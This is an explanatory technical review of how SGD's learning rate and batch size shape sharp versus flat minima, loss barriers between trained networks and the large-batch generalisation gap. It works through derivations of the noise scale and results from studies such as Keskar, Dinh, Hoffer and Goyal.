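# SGD noise scale and basin selection: do learning rate and batch size decide where a network ends up and how well trained models connect?

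## SGD noise, minima and basins: the question

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the standard method for training neural networks. It adjusts a network's weights, the numbers that determine its output, in many small steps. It calculates each step from a small random sample of the training data, which makes the steps noisy. The strength of this noise is controlled by the learning rate, which sets how long each step is, and the batch size, which sets how many examples are in each sample. Since 2016 many researchers have argued that the strength of the noise shapes the outcome of training. The outcomes they consider now include how much the loss rises if the final weights shift a little, whether two training runs arrive at related solutions, and whether averaging the weights from two runs gives a network that works.

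### One training step

Training needs a measure of how wrong the network is. For a single training example i, the loss ℓᵢ(w) is a number that is large when the network with weights w does badly on that example. Averaging over all N training examples gives the training loss:

L(w) = (1/N) · Σ ℓᵢ(w)

The data stay fixed, so L depends on the weights alone. With two weights, one could draw L as a landscape, with the weights as the position and the loss as the height. Even a small image classifier has a few hundred thousand weights, too many to draw, but most of the subject's vocabulary (valleys, basins, barriers) comes from the two-weight picture.

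The gradient ∇L(w) points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so gradient descent steps the opposite way. Computing the gradient over the whole dataset for every step is expensive. SGD instead draws a minibatch of B examples and uses their average gradient:

new w = w − η · (1/B) · Σ ∇ℓᵢ(w), summing over the minibatch only

Let η be the learning rate, B the batch size and N the number of training examples. Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, give 32 to 512 examples as the usual range for B. An epoch is one pass through the dataset and takes N/B updates. CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training images, so a batch size of 128 gives about 391 updates per epoch and a batch size of 4,096 gives about 12. Raising the batch size while keeping the number of epochs fixed therefore means less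 gradient noise and also far fewer updates, and it is easy to credit one of these changes with the effect of the other.

The minibatch gradient equals the full gradient plus an error. The error averages to zero over many draws, and its variance is proportional to 1/B, where B is the batch size. Each update multiplies this error by the learning rate η. Much of the literature therefore uses the noise ratio η/B, which stays the same when both settings double. *A Bayesian Perspective on Generalization and Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Smith and Le, 2017) derives a closely related noise scale, g = η(N/B − 1), where N is the dataset size. This scale falls to zero when the batch is the whole dataset. Many training recipes also use momentum, which carries a share μ of the previous update into the next one. The noise ratio then becomes η/(B(1 − μ)), so the common choice μ = 0.9 raises it tenfold.

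### What differs between two runs

Two runs of the same training program can differ in three main ways: the program draws the initial weights at random, shuffles the training data once or before every epoch, and often alters the examples at random, for instance by flipping or cropping an image (data augmentation). *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization* (Summers and Dinneen, 2021) describes these along with smaller differences, such as rounding in the hardware.

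*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues, 2019) uses "SGD noise" for the data order and augmentation, and treats the initial weights separately. This separation is useful because an experimenter can start two runs from identical weights and let only the noise differ. The strength of the noise is also distinct from the particular random draw. Two runs with η = 0.1 and B = 128 on the same data have equally strong noise, but if they shuffle the data differently, they have different draws and will end with different weights.

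Networks trained with different random seeds can reach nearly the same accuracy while disagreeing on individual images. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained the same network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times and changed only the random seed. Test accuracy averaged 94.42%, with a standard deviation of about 0.15 percentage points. Most of that spread was luck, because the quarter of runs that did best on one half of the test images did only 0.02% better than average on the other half. Yet only about 36% of the networks classified one of the test images correctly. It is less clear which source of randomness contributes most. Some studies that Jordan reviews point to the initial weights and another to the data order, while Summers and Dinneen found that changing a single bit of the starting weights produced as much disagreement between runs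 as all the sources together. Jordan reproduced that last result but found that it depends on how long training lasts.

So to tell whether two runs found the same solution, one has to look at the weights and the loss around them, not just at accuracy.

### Sharp and flat minima

A minimum is a point where the loss is lower than anywhere nearby. The gradient there is zero, so we describe the loss around it by its curvature. The Hessian is the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, and its eigenvalues give the curvature along a set of perpendicular directions. Moving a distance d from the minimum along a direction with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by about ½λd². For d = 0.1, the loss rises by about 0.05 if λ = 10 and by about 5 if λ = 1,000.

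Sharpness usually means the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian of the loss. At a flat minimum sharpness is low, and the weights can shift somewhat without raising the loss much. Many researchers expect networks at flat minima to do better on new data, because a slight mismatch between the training data and the test data should then raise the loss only a little. A sharp minimum can be steep in only a few directions. Keskar and colleagues sampled the loss around the sharp minima in their experiments and found that it climbed steeply in only around 5% of the directions.

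Researchers measure sharpness in several ways, and the choice can matter. Computing the Hessian of a large network takes a lot of computation, so Keskar and colleagues searched a small box around each solution for the highest loss. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (Xu, Beneventano and colleagues, 2026) uses the trace of the Hessian, which is the sum of its eigenvalues. At a minimum, the largest eigenvalue lies between the trace divided by the number of weights and the trace itself, so for a network with a million weights the upper bound is a million times the lower one. Networks that compute the same function can also differ in sharpness. In a network with two linear layers, doubling the weights of one layer and halving those of the other changes the curvature but leaves every output the same.

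### Two meanings of "basin"

Keskar and colleagues write about the "basin of attraction" of a minimum, the surrounding region from which training returns to that minimum. A run escapes the basin when noise moves it far enough from the minimum.

The other meaning of "basin" is about pairs of trained networks. *The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks* (Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues, 2021) puts two networks in the same basin if the loss does not rise on the straight line between their weights. *What is being transferred in transfer learning?* (Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang, 2020) had already noted that the literature used the word loosely, and formally defined a basin as a convex set of weights, one that contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. The loss stays close to its average inside the set and is higher just outside.

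The path must be straight because curved paths of low loss are too easy to find. Work published in 2018 had shown that they connect even independently trained networks, so if any path counted, practically all good solutions would share one basin and the term would not distinguish between them. The straight line is also useful in practice because its midpoint is the network obtained by averaging the two sets of weights.

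"Basin" has this linear sense here unless a source means the region around one minimum. The two senses differ because a linearly connected set can contain points of quite different curvature, so a run can move from a sharp spot to a flatter one without leaving the set. Some papers don't distinguish the two. *Linear Mode Connectivity under Data Shifts for Deep Ensembles of Image Classifiers* (Hepburn, Zielke and Raulf, 2025), for example, uses "local minimum" and "basin" interchangeably. Even in the linear sense, inferring a shared basin from a flat line between two networks is a small leap, because the flat line is evidence only about that line. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, note that a rise on the line proves the two networks belong to different convex basins, but that the converse requires extra assumptions.

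### The loss barrier

The loss barrier puts a number on the rise. Take two trained networks with weights w₁ and w₂, walk along the line αw₁ + (1 − α)w₂ with α running from 0 to 1, and record the loss at each point. The barrier is the highest loss on the line minus the average loss of the two endpoints:

barrier = max over α of L(αw₁ + (1 − α)w₂) − ½(L(w₁) + L(w₂))

Suppose the endpoints have losses of 0.30 and 0.34, and the highest loss on the line between them is 0.95. The average of the endpoints is 0.32, so the barrier is 0.95 − 0.32 = 0.63. This is a high barrier, since the highest loss is nearly three times the endpoints' average. If the highest loss were instead 0.34, at the worse endpoint, the barrier would be 0.02, and most researchers would call the two networks linearly connected.

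Two networks are linearly mode connected when the barrier between them is near zero, with the cutoff set by convention. Frankle and colleagues applied the same subtraction to the error rate, evaluated 30 evenly spaced points on the line, and counted a rise of less than 2 percentage points as no barrier. Averaging the weights of two linearly connected networks hurts performance little or not at all, which is why *Model Merging* (2026) treats connectivity as the foundation for merging, or averaging several trained networks into one.

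Entezari and colleagues use a second version of the formula, which subtracts the interpolated endpoint losses, αL(w₁) + (1 − α)L(w₂), instead of their average. The two versions agree if the endpoints have equal losses. If the endpoint losses are 0.10 and 0.90 and the loss climbs in a straight line between them, the average version gives a barrier of 0.40 although there is no hump, and the interpolated version gives zero. Recent papers use both versions. *BUMP* (2026) defines the barrier with the average, for networks of roughly equal loss, and *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) uses the interpolated form. The choice rarely changes a conclusion for well-matched copies of one network.

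The choice between training and test loss can affect whether a barrier appears. Hepburn and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on separate halves of CIFAR-10 and found no barrier in the test loss between them, yet the accuracy of the interpolated networks fell by about 16% on average. They attribute this to overfitting. The endpoints were confidently wrong on many test images, and interpolation may have made those mistakes less confident, lowering the loss enough to hide the barrier.

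Neuron order is a further complication. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, moves the network to a different point in weight space without changing what it computes, but the loss can rise along the straight line between the two points. Entezari and colleagues conjectured that most solutions SGD finds would share one basin if their neurons were reordered to match. Measuring the barrier without reordering tests only whether two networks can be averaged as they stand.

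### Three claims about noise

People often run together three statements about what the noise does. They need different experiments, and one can be true while another is false.

Claim (a) is that the noise level decides whether a run ends in a sharp or a flat minimum. Keskar and colleagues gave it its modern form, in which noisy gradients push a run out of sharp minima and large batches leave it stuck in them. Testing this requires measuring the curvature at the endpoints of runs that differ in η/B. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) did so in *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent*, using MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. They ran 20 runs per setting, with learning rates from 0.002 to 0.1 and batch sizes from 10 to 500, and found flatter endpoints at stronger noise. Xu and colleagues disagree about the mechanism. They solved a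 simplified network exactly and found that SGD prefers solutions where the gradient fluctuates least from batch to batch. These are the flattest solutions only when errors in the labels are equally large across all the outputs. When the errors are uneven, SGD moves towards sharper solutions, sometimes much sharper. Their theorem takes the learning rate towards zero, so it describes which solutions SGD prefers but is less informative about how a larger η/B would change the result.

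Claim (b) is that the noise level decides whether copies of one network end in the same basin. A branching experiment tests this by copying a network at some step of training, continuing the copies with different draws of the noise, and measuring the barrier between them at the end. Noise is not the only factor, since Kwok and colleagues gave both copies identical noise and could still separate them by altering a single weight early in training. The open question is whether less noisy training keeps copies together when noisier training would separate them.

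Claim (c) is that the noise level determines how similar the copies are and how well they merge. Similarity can mean the distance between the weights, the angle between them, or how often two networks make the same mistakes. Mergeability is the accuracy of the averaged network compared with that of a single one. This claim differs from claim (b) because two identical copies have a barrier of exactly zero, yet averaging them doesn't improve accuracy. For merging to be useful, the networks must be close enough to average but different enough for the average to be an improvement.

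Claims (a) and (b) imply opposite choices of noise level, with more noise favouring a flat minimum and less noise helping to keep copies in one basin. Hepburn and colleagues assert both claims. In their experiments, larger batches and smaller learning rates brought the barriers between networks back down towards zero. They also hold that large batches lead to sharper minima, but rely on earlier work for this. Yang and colleagues saw the conflict in one set of runs. All the runs at a given setting started from the same weights, and as the noise grew stronger, the endpoints became flatter and further apart.

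Both claims can be true, because sharpness describes the surroundings of one endpoint and the barrier describes the line between two. Two flat endpoints can have a ridge between them, and two fairly sharp ones can share a basin. But if both claims hold, no single noise level is best for everything, and merging should work best somewhere in the middle. *How does the optimizer implicitly bias the model merging loss landscape?* (Zhang, Theus and colleagues, 2025) found that the gain from averaging two image classifiers rose with η/B, peaked and then fell. This is consistent with both claims, but it does not show whether the fall at high noise comes from copies ending up in separate basins or from each copy training badly.

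## 1997 to 2017: large batches, sharp minima and the generalisation gap

The idea that flat minima generalise well is older than the interest in batch size. *Flat Minima* (Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1997) describes a flat minimum as a wide, connected region of weight space where the training error stays about the same. Its argument that such minima generalise well is based on the number of bits needed to specify the weights.

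A network at a flat minimum can be described in fewer bits than one at a sharp minimum, because its weights can be given less precisely without spoiling the network. Hochreiter and Schmidhuber drew a box around the solution, within which each weight can move by up to some distance Δ in either direction while the network's outputs hardly change. Up to a constant, the number of bits needed to describe the weights is the sum of −log₂ Δ over all of them. A weight with Δ = 1/4 takes 2 bits and a weight with Δ = 1/1,024 takes 10, so across 1,000 weights the flatter network takes 8,000 fewer bits. Under the minimum description length principle, a rule from statistics, the best model is the one that gives the shortest total description of the data. By that principle, the flatter network should do better on new examples.

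Hochreiter and Schmidhuber wrote an algorithm that added the bit count to the training error as a penalty, and noise played no part in it. They trained networks with 20 hidden neurons on 200 examples of a two-class task where no method can get below 9.27% error. Ten ordinary networks ended 1.10 to 1.37 percentage points above that floor, and ten networks with the penalty ended 0.00 to 0.25 points above it.

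### Small batches against large ones

Keskar and colleagues connected flatness to batch size almost twenty years later. Practitioners already knew that large batches reduced test accuracy, a drop known as the generalisation gap, and wanted to avoid it because large batches are easy to split across many processors. Keskar and colleagues trained six image and speech classifiers with a batch size of 256, and again with a tenth of the training data in each batch, which is 5,000 images on CIFAR-10. They used Adam, a variant of SGD that adapts the step length for each weight. They repeated each experiment from five random starting points and trained until the loss stopped improving.

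The search for the highest nearby training loss allowed each weight wᵢ to move by at most ε(|wᵢ| + 1), with ε = 0.001. The sharpness score is 100 times the rise in loss, divided by one plus the original loss.

| Network | Data | Test accuracy, B = 256 | Test accuracy, large batch | Sharpness, B = 256 | Sharpness, large batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1, fully connected | MNIST | 98.03% | 97.81% | 1.2 | 205 |
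| F2, fully connected | TIMIT (speech) | 64.02% | 59.45% | 1.4 | 311 |
| C1, shallow convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 80.04% | 77.26% | 28.6 | 707 |
| C2, deep convolutional | CIFAR-10 | 89.24% | 87.26% | 8.7 | 925 |
| C3, shallow convolutional | CIFAR-100 | 49.58% | 46.45% | 29.9 | 259 |
| C4, deep convolutional | CIFAR-100 | 63.08% | 57.81% | 12.8 | 422 |

Training accuracy was above 98% in every case, so the large-batch networks had learned the training data. For a network with a training loss near zero, a score of 205 means that changing the weights by little more than a thousandth can raise the loss to about 2, close to the 2.3 of a network that guesses at random among ten classes. The search ran for only ten iterations, so the true maximum loss may be higher. Restricting the search to 100 random directions gave lower scores, but the large-batch solutions remained far sharper than the small-batch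 ones.

Within each row, the sharper network is less accurate. The pattern is weaker across rows. F1 became more than 160 times sharper and lost 0.22 points of accuracy, while C3 became about 9 times sharper and lost 3.13.

Keskar and colleagues also plotted the loss along the straight line through one small-batch and one large-batch solution, extending the line by its own length at both ends. The loss rose much more steeply around the large-batch solution, and a plot along a curved path between the two looked similar. They used the line to compare the surroundings of the two solutions, whereas later researchers used the same kind of line to measure barriers. The line plot is weaker evidence than the box search because it covers only one direction out of a very large number.

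In their last experiment, Keskar and colleagues switched from small to large batches partway through training. They trained a network for 100 epochs with B = 256, saving the weights after each epoch, and then trained for another 100 epochs with large batches from each of the 100 saved points. The large-batch runs that started from the earliest points still ended in sharp minima with low accuracy. Those that started after enough small-batch epochs reached flatter minima and higher accuracy. Keskar and colleagues concluded that small batches first explore and then find a flat minimum, after which large batches can complete the training.

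This result suggests that large-batch training doesn't reach sharp minima from every starting point. It cannot show that noise caused small-batch training to explore more, because small-batch training also makes more updates, about 195 per epoch on CIFAR-10 compared with 10 for large batches. The small-batch solutions also lay 3 to 10 times further from the starting weights, but either the noise or the extra updates could have caused this.

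Heavy data augmentation, one of the paper's attempted remedies, complicates the link between sharp minima and poor generalisation. It removed the generalisation gap in two of the four networks, but all four large-batch networks remained sharp, with scores from 104 to 469. With the same augmentation at both batch sizes, large-batch C2 reached 90.26% against 89.82% for small batches, and C4 reached 65.88% against 63.05%. Large-batch training still trailed by one or two points on the two shallow networks.

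### Same function, different curvature

Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) objected in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* that sharpness depends on how a network's function is expressed in terms of its parameters. Their argument uses the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a common activation function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Multiplying a ReLU's input by a positive number α therefore multiplies its output by α.

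Take a network with two layers of weights, θ₁ and θ₂, and a ReLU between them. Multiply θ₁ by α and divide θ₂ by α. The signal leaving the first layer is α times larger, the second layer shrinks it by the same factor, and the output is the same for every possible input. The network makes exactly the same predictions and so generalises exactly as well. The Hessian does change, block by block:

- the block for θ₁ is divided by α²
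- the block for θ₂ is multiplied by α²
- the mixed block stays the same

The simplest case is a network with one weight a in the first layer and one weight b in the second, trained on a single example with input 1 and target 1. For positive a, the loss is ½(ab − 1)², which is zero whenever ab = 1. At such a point the Hessian has b² and a² on its diagonal and 1 in the other two places. Its eigenvalues are 0 and a² + b², and the larger one is the sharpness. With a = b = 1, the sharpness is 2. Rescaling with α = 10 gives a = 10 and b = 0.1, which raises the sharpness to 100.01. The sharpness grows without limit as α increases.

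Dinh and colleagues proved the general version: every minimum with a non-zero Hessian has an exact twin with arbitrarily high sharpness. In deeper networks, rescaling can raise many eigenvalues at once, so it doesn't help to ignore a few steep directions. Other definitions fail too:

- **Volume of the low-loss region.** This is infinite for every minimum, because the region follows the curve of equivalent solutions without end. All minima then count as equally flat.
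- **Keskar and colleagues' worst nearby loss.** Shrinking the first layer far enough brings the all-zero layer inside the search region. There the network gives the same output for every input, so the loss is high.

They could not use layer rescaling to break the version that searches only random directions. That version did fail once they allowed weight normalisation, which stores each weight vector as a length and a direction.

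The objection bears on the 2016 results because all six of Keskar and colleagues' networks used batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network to a standard size. Multiplying the weights just before such a layer by a constant c leaves the output unchanged but divides the curvature of the loss with respect to them by c². The small-batch solutions had travelled much further from the start, and if their weights were also larger, some of their flatness could come from weight size alone. The width of the search box is proportional to |wᵢ| + 1, but for weights well below 1 the added 1 dominates, so the box corrects for little of this effect.

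### Replies to the rescaling argument

A sharp twin can exist without SGD ever ending up there. Near a minimum, one gradient step with learning rate η turns a displacement d along a direction with curvature λ into (1 − ηλ)d. If ηλ is above 2, the displacement grows with every step and training moves away from the minimum. In the two-weight example with η = 0.1, a displacement shrinks to 0.8 of its size per step at a = b = 1, while at the rescaled twin it grows about ninefold and changes sign. At this learning rate, training can therefore settle at the first network but not at its twin, even though both make the same predictions.

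*Why flatness does and does not correlate with generalization* (2021) reports that rescaling a network by α = 5 in the middle of training produced gradients so large that they could push SGD away from the function it had found. Curvature therefore affects where a run settles, whether or not it predicts test accuracy, and the rescaling objection does not refute the claim that noise selects for low curvature.

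The same arithmetic gives a rival explanation for flat endpoints, because the limit of 2/η on the curvature comes from the step length and applies even without noise. *A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2023) reviews several studies of full-batch gradient descent in which the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian became inversely proportional to the learning rate. If sharpness falls as η/B rises, part of the effect may therefore come from η alone.

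Another reply was to change the measure of sharpness so that rescaling doesn't affect it. *Minimum sharpness* (2021) uses the smallest trace of the Hessian that any rescaling can reach. In the example, the trace a² + b² is lowest at a = b = 1, so both twins score 2. Adaptive sharpness, also from 2021, lets each weight move in proportion to its own size, which means multiplying each entry of the Hessian by the sizes of the two weights it belongs to. Since ab = 1, every entry becomes 1, and the largest eigenvalue is 2 for both twins. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that adaptive sharpness doesn't change under such rescalings, including those in ResNets (convolutional networks with shortcut connections) and vision transformers. Smith and Le gave a Bayesian reply, using a quantity that penalises sharp minima but doesn't depend on the parametrisation.

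### Two attempts to close the gap

In 2017, two groups removed the generalisation gap by changing the training recipe, which should not have been possible if large batches inevitably led to sharp minima.

*Train longer, generalize better* (Hoffer, Hubara and Soudry, 2017) attributed the generalisation gap to the small number of updates in large-batch training. The weights' distance from their starting point, measured while the learning rate was still high, grew as the logarithm of the number of updates. Doubling that distance therefore takes roughly the square of the number of updates, whereas an ordinary random walk on flat ground needs only four times as many, because its distance grows as the square root of the number of steps.

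They explained this logarithmic pattern with a model from physics, in which a particle wanders over a random landscape. The further the particle goes, the higher the barriers it has to cross, and the time to cross a barrier grows exponentially with its height. All batch sizes showed the pattern, but in a fixed number of epochs the large-batch runs took far fewer steps and stopped closer to the start. They would not reach a wide minimum that was far away.

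The physical explanation for the logarithmic growth is less certain than the measurement. Hoffer and colleagues themselves mention later work showing that weights also grow logarithmically in logistic regression on separable data, where there are no barriers to cross.

Their remedy had three parts, which they applied one after another to a batch size of 4,096:

1. **A higher learning rate.** The random part of one update has a variance proportional to η²/B. To keep it constant, they raised η with the square root of B. Going from B = 128 to 4,096 multiplies the learning rate by about 5.7.
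2. **Ghost batch normalisation.** They computed the normalisation statistics on groups of 128 examples, as a small-batch run would.
3. **Equal updates.** They stretched the schedule so that the large-batch run took as many steps as the small-batch run, which meant up to 32 times as many epochs.

For ResNet-44 on CIFAR-10, validation accuracy was 92.83% with small batches and 86.10% with large ones. Raising the learning rate increased the large-batch accuracy to 89.30%, adding ghost batch normalisation increased it to 90.50%, and then training for as many updates as the small-batch run increased it to 93.07%. With all three changes, large batches were more accurate than small ones on five of the six networks and 0.13 points less accurate on the sixth.

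Keskar and colleagues had also trained until the loss stopped improving, and the gap remained. Hoffer and colleagues reply that accuracy keeps improving during the high-learning-rate phase even when neither training nor validation error visibly changes, so a plateau is a poor signal to stop. But their fix does not reduce the number of training steps, and the large-batch networks also made many more passes over the training data than the small-batch ones.

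Goyal, Dollár and colleagues (2017), in *Accurate, Large Minibatch SGD*, closed the generalisation gap without extra epochs. They trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, for 90 epochs at every batch size. They used the linear scaling rule, which scales the learning rate in proportion to the batch size.

The linear scaling rule comes from comparing k small steps, each with learning rate η, to one large step on the same examples. The small steps move the weights by η times the sum of k batch gradients, each taken at slightly different weights. The large step moves them by its own learning rate times the average of the k batch gradients at the starting weights. If the gradients barely change over the k steps, the two movements nearly match when the large step's learning rate is kη. This assumption fails at the start of training, when the network changes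 quickly, so Goyal and colleagues added a warmup that raises the learning rate gradually over the first five epochs.

| Batch size | Learning rate | Warmup | Validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.1 | none | 23.60% |
| 8,192 | 0.1 (unchanged) | none | 41.67% |
| 8,192 | 0.57 (square-root rule) | gradual | 26.22% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 (linear rule) | none | 24.84% |
| 8,192 | 3.2 (linear rule) | five epochs at 0.1 | 25.88% |
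| 8,192 | 3.2 (linear rule) | gradual | 23.74% |
| 16,384 | 6.4 (linear rule) | gradual | 24.79% |

Goyal and colleagues concluded that large batches mainly make optimisation difficult. The run without warmup had a training error about 2.1 points above the baseline and a validation error about 1.2 points above it, so it had failed to fit the training data well. Runs with matching final validation errors also had matching training curves. The features learned with B = 8,192 transferred to object detection as well as the baseline's did, but those learned with B = 16,384 did worse.

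A noise explanation fits the successful run equally well. The linear rule keeps the noise ratio η/B fixed, since 0.1/256 equals 3.2/8,192. The run with the square-root rule had a noise ratio 5.7 times lower and lost 2.6 points, though its smaller steps may also have left it undertrained. The noise ratio can't explain the failure at a batch size of 16,384, where η/B is still the same but the very long steps cause separate problems.

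Goyal and colleagues matched the small-batch baseline with about 14,000 updates instead of 450,000, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the number of updates is what matters. Comparing total gradient noise brings this result closer to that of Hoffer and colleagues. If each step adds variance proportional to η²/B, an epoch of N/B steps adds variance proportional to N(η/B)². The linear rule, which Goyal and colleagues used with equal epochs, therefore keeps the noise per epoch constant. The square-root rule, which Hoffer and colleagues used with equal steps, keeps the noise per step constant. Both recipes leave the total noise over the run about the same as in the small-batch baseline, provided the gradients vary about as much in both runs.

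How well the linear rule works also depends on the dataset and the network. Hoffer and colleagues found that it worked less well on CIFAR-10, and *Large Batch Training of Convolutional Networks* (2017) reports that AlexNet, an older image classifier, was hard to scale beyond a batch of about 2,000 because training diverged at the higher learning rates. The results from Hoffer's and Goyal's groups show that a large batch need not reduce accuracy, but neither group measured sharpness, so it is unclear whether the repaired runs ended in flatter minima. Later studies tested the noise and optimisation explanations more directly by tuning the learning rate for each batch size.

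### Does flatness predict generalisation?

In most work on this question since then, researchers have trained many networks with different settings and checked whether the flatter ones do better on new data. The usual statistic is Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of network pairs that the flatness measure orders correctly minus the share it orders wrongly. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no relation.

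Early evidence linked flatness to better generalisation. A 2019 study compared more than 40 measures on over 10,000 trained networks, and according to *Efficiently Seeking Flat Minima for Better Generalization in Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025), measures based on sharpness had the highest correlations with generalisation. A 2020 follow-up warned that such average correlations can hide settings in which a measure fails badly. Both studies used small image datasets.

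Andriushchenko and colleagues tested larger, more modern networks using adaptive sharpness, a measure to which the rescaling objection doesn't apply. For 56 vision transformers trained on ImageNet, the correlation between sharpness and test error was close to zero or negative. They also fine-tuned pretrained image and language models. Overall, sharpness correlated more closely with training settings such as the learning rate than with test error, and a higher learning rate went with better generalisation in some setups and worse in others. In several cases, the sharper networks did better on images unlike the training data.

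That result is compatible with the idea that training settings decide how sharp a minimum is. But it counts against the link between sharpness and accuracy that the 2016 experiments suggested, at least for large transformers.

Studies since 2023 have reached different conclusions, partly because they compare different things. *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2026) comes closest to repeating the 2016 comparison. Its small-batch model had a top Hessian eigenvalue of 0.19 and 85.78% test accuracy, against 2.24 and 84.17% for the large-batch model. The paper suggests that batch normalisation partly protects the comparison from the rescaling objection, but this is doubtful, since one can rescale the weights before a batch-normalisation layer without changing the network's output. Still, the direction of the result agrees with Keskar and colleagues.

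Changing flatness directly would give stronger evidence than a correlation. *An accurate flatness measure to estimate the generalization performance of CNN models* (2026) describes an experiment in which models trained with a penalty that pushed them away from flat solutions took much longer to generalise. But Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams (2025), in *A Function-Centric Perspective on Flat and Sharp Minima*, found that common ways of improving a network often led to sharper minima. These included weight decay, data augmentation and even sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method designed to reduce sharpness. The sharper networks could also be more accurate and better calibrated. They argue that some functions need a sharper minimum. In a synthetic task, a tighter boundary between two classes raised the sharpness even when the network generalised perfectly.

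The most relevant test for the noise question is a grid that varies only the learning rate and the batch size. *Generalization at the Edge of Stability* (2026) reports one, with five values of each, for small fully connected networks on MNIST. The largest value of the paper's own sharpness measure had a weak negative correlation with the difference between training and test performance. A measure that uses more of the spectrum did better. New measures often do best in the papers that introduce them, and the way the comparison is done sometimes favours them. *Rényi Sharpness* (2025) reports stronger correlations for its measure than for competing ones, but the measure has an adjustable parameter, and the paper reports the result for the parameter value with the highest correlation.

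*Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues, 2026) extended the 2019 benchmark to corrupted versions of the CIFAR-10 test images. Sharpness looked promising on the clean images, but on the corrupted ones its usefulness depended on the architecture and the type of corruption. No family of measures was reliable in every setting.

The newest broad correlation study offers a reason for some of the disagreement. In *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combined sharpness with the complexity of the network and tested sixteen pairs of measures. Whenever one of two networks was both flatter and simpler than the other, they checked whether it still had the larger gap between test and training loss, and counted how often this happened. Random ordering would give about 50%.

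Curvature at the solution often did no better than chance. For a ResNet-18 without batch normalisation, with the size of the weights as the complexity measure, the order was wrong in 49.5% of cases. When Cheng and colleagues replaced the curvature with the average rise in loss after shifting every weight at random by about half its size, this fell to 3.4%. For VGG-13, a similar network, it fell from 61.0% to 3.0%.

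The choice of complexity measure also mattered. Across four pooled architectures, the size of the weights gave errors of 29.9% even with the wider shifts, while the size of the network's outputs on a fixed set of images gave 2.1%. When the pair included output size, curvature at a point did almost as well as the wider measure for several convolutional networks, which suggests that output size accounted for much of the accuracy. No pair explained a WideResNet without batch normalisation well, and the combinations that worked best elsewhere gave errors of about 31% on it.

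The theory of SGD noise mostly deals with the Hessian at a minimum, but shifting every weight by half its size goes far beyond the region where the Hessian describes the loss. The property that best predicted generalisation here is closer to Hochreiter and Schmidhuber's wide box than to the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, and a noise level that selects for low curvature may not select for that property.

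## 2017: how the noise scale is derived and what it predicts

Goyal and colleagues derived the linear scaling rule by comparing many small steps with one large step. Later in 2017, two groups reached the same rule by studying the noise in SGD. Smith and Le derived the noise scale g, and Jastrzębski, Kenton and colleagues (2017), in *Three Factors Influencing Minima in SGD*, worked with the ratio η/B. Both groups modeled the weights as a particle that moves downhill while random noise pushes it around, and the noise scale measures the strength of that noise. With stronger assumptions, it also gives the probability that a run ends in one basin rather than another. In this theory, "basin" means the region around one minimum, not a set of linearly connected networks.

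### Deriving g from a single update

Smith and Le use the summed loss C(w) = Σ ℓᵢ(w), which is N times the average loss L(w). They divide the learning rate by N to compensate, so the update is still ordinary SGD:

Δw = −(η/N) · (∇C + δ)

Here ∇C is the gradient over all N examples, and δ is the error from estimating it with a minibatch. The plan is to find the variance that δ adds to one update, write a continuous equation whose noise has an unknown strength g, and choose g so that this noise adds the same variance over the time of one update.

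Consider a single weight, and let σ² be the variance of its gradient from one training example to the next. The average of B randomly drawn gradients has a variance of about σ²/B. Drawing without replacement lowers this to σ²(1/B − 1/N), which is zero when the batch contains every example. SGD estimates ∇C by multiplying the batch average by N, and this multiplies the variance by N²:

variance of δ = N²σ²(1/B − 1/N) = N(N/B − 1)σ²

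The update multiplies δ by η/N, so the random part of one update has variance

(η/N)² · N(N/B − 1)σ² = η²(N/B − 1)σ²/N

Next, Smith and Le replace the separate steps with continuous motion. They use a stochastic differential equation, which is an equation of motion with a random term:

dw/dt = −∇C + noise(t)

The noise averages to zero, and its values at different moments are independent. Over a time T it moves the weight by a random amount with variance gσ²T. One SGD update corresponds to a time of η/N, because that is how long −∇C has to act to move the weight by −(η/N)∇C. The noise therefore adds a variance of gσ²η/N per update. Setting the two variances equal gives

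gσ²η/N = η²(N/B − 1)σ²/N, so g = η(N/B − 1)

When the batch is small compared with the dataset, g is roughly ηN/B. With many weights, σ² becomes a covariance matrix, but it still appears on both sides and cancels, so g is the same.

For a dataset of 50,000 examples, the size of CIFAR-10's training set, the formula gives these values:

| Learning rate η | Batch size B | g = η(N/B − 1) | Approximation ηN/B |
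|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 128 | 39.0 | 39.1 |
| 0.1 | 1,024 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| 0.8 | 1,024 | 38.3 | 39.1 |
| 0.1 | 25,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 50,000 | 0 | 0.1 |

Multiplying the batch size by 8 divides the noise scale by about 8, and multiplying the learning rate by 8 restores it, which is the linear scaling rule. The approximation fails only when the batch is a large part of the dataset.

The approximate noise scale ηN/B also equals the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates per epoch. At η = 0.1 and B = 128, an epoch has 391 updates, so the learning rates add up to about 39. Many experiments on noise fix the number of epochs, so the run with the higher noise scale also has a larger total, which could by itself explain a difference between runs.

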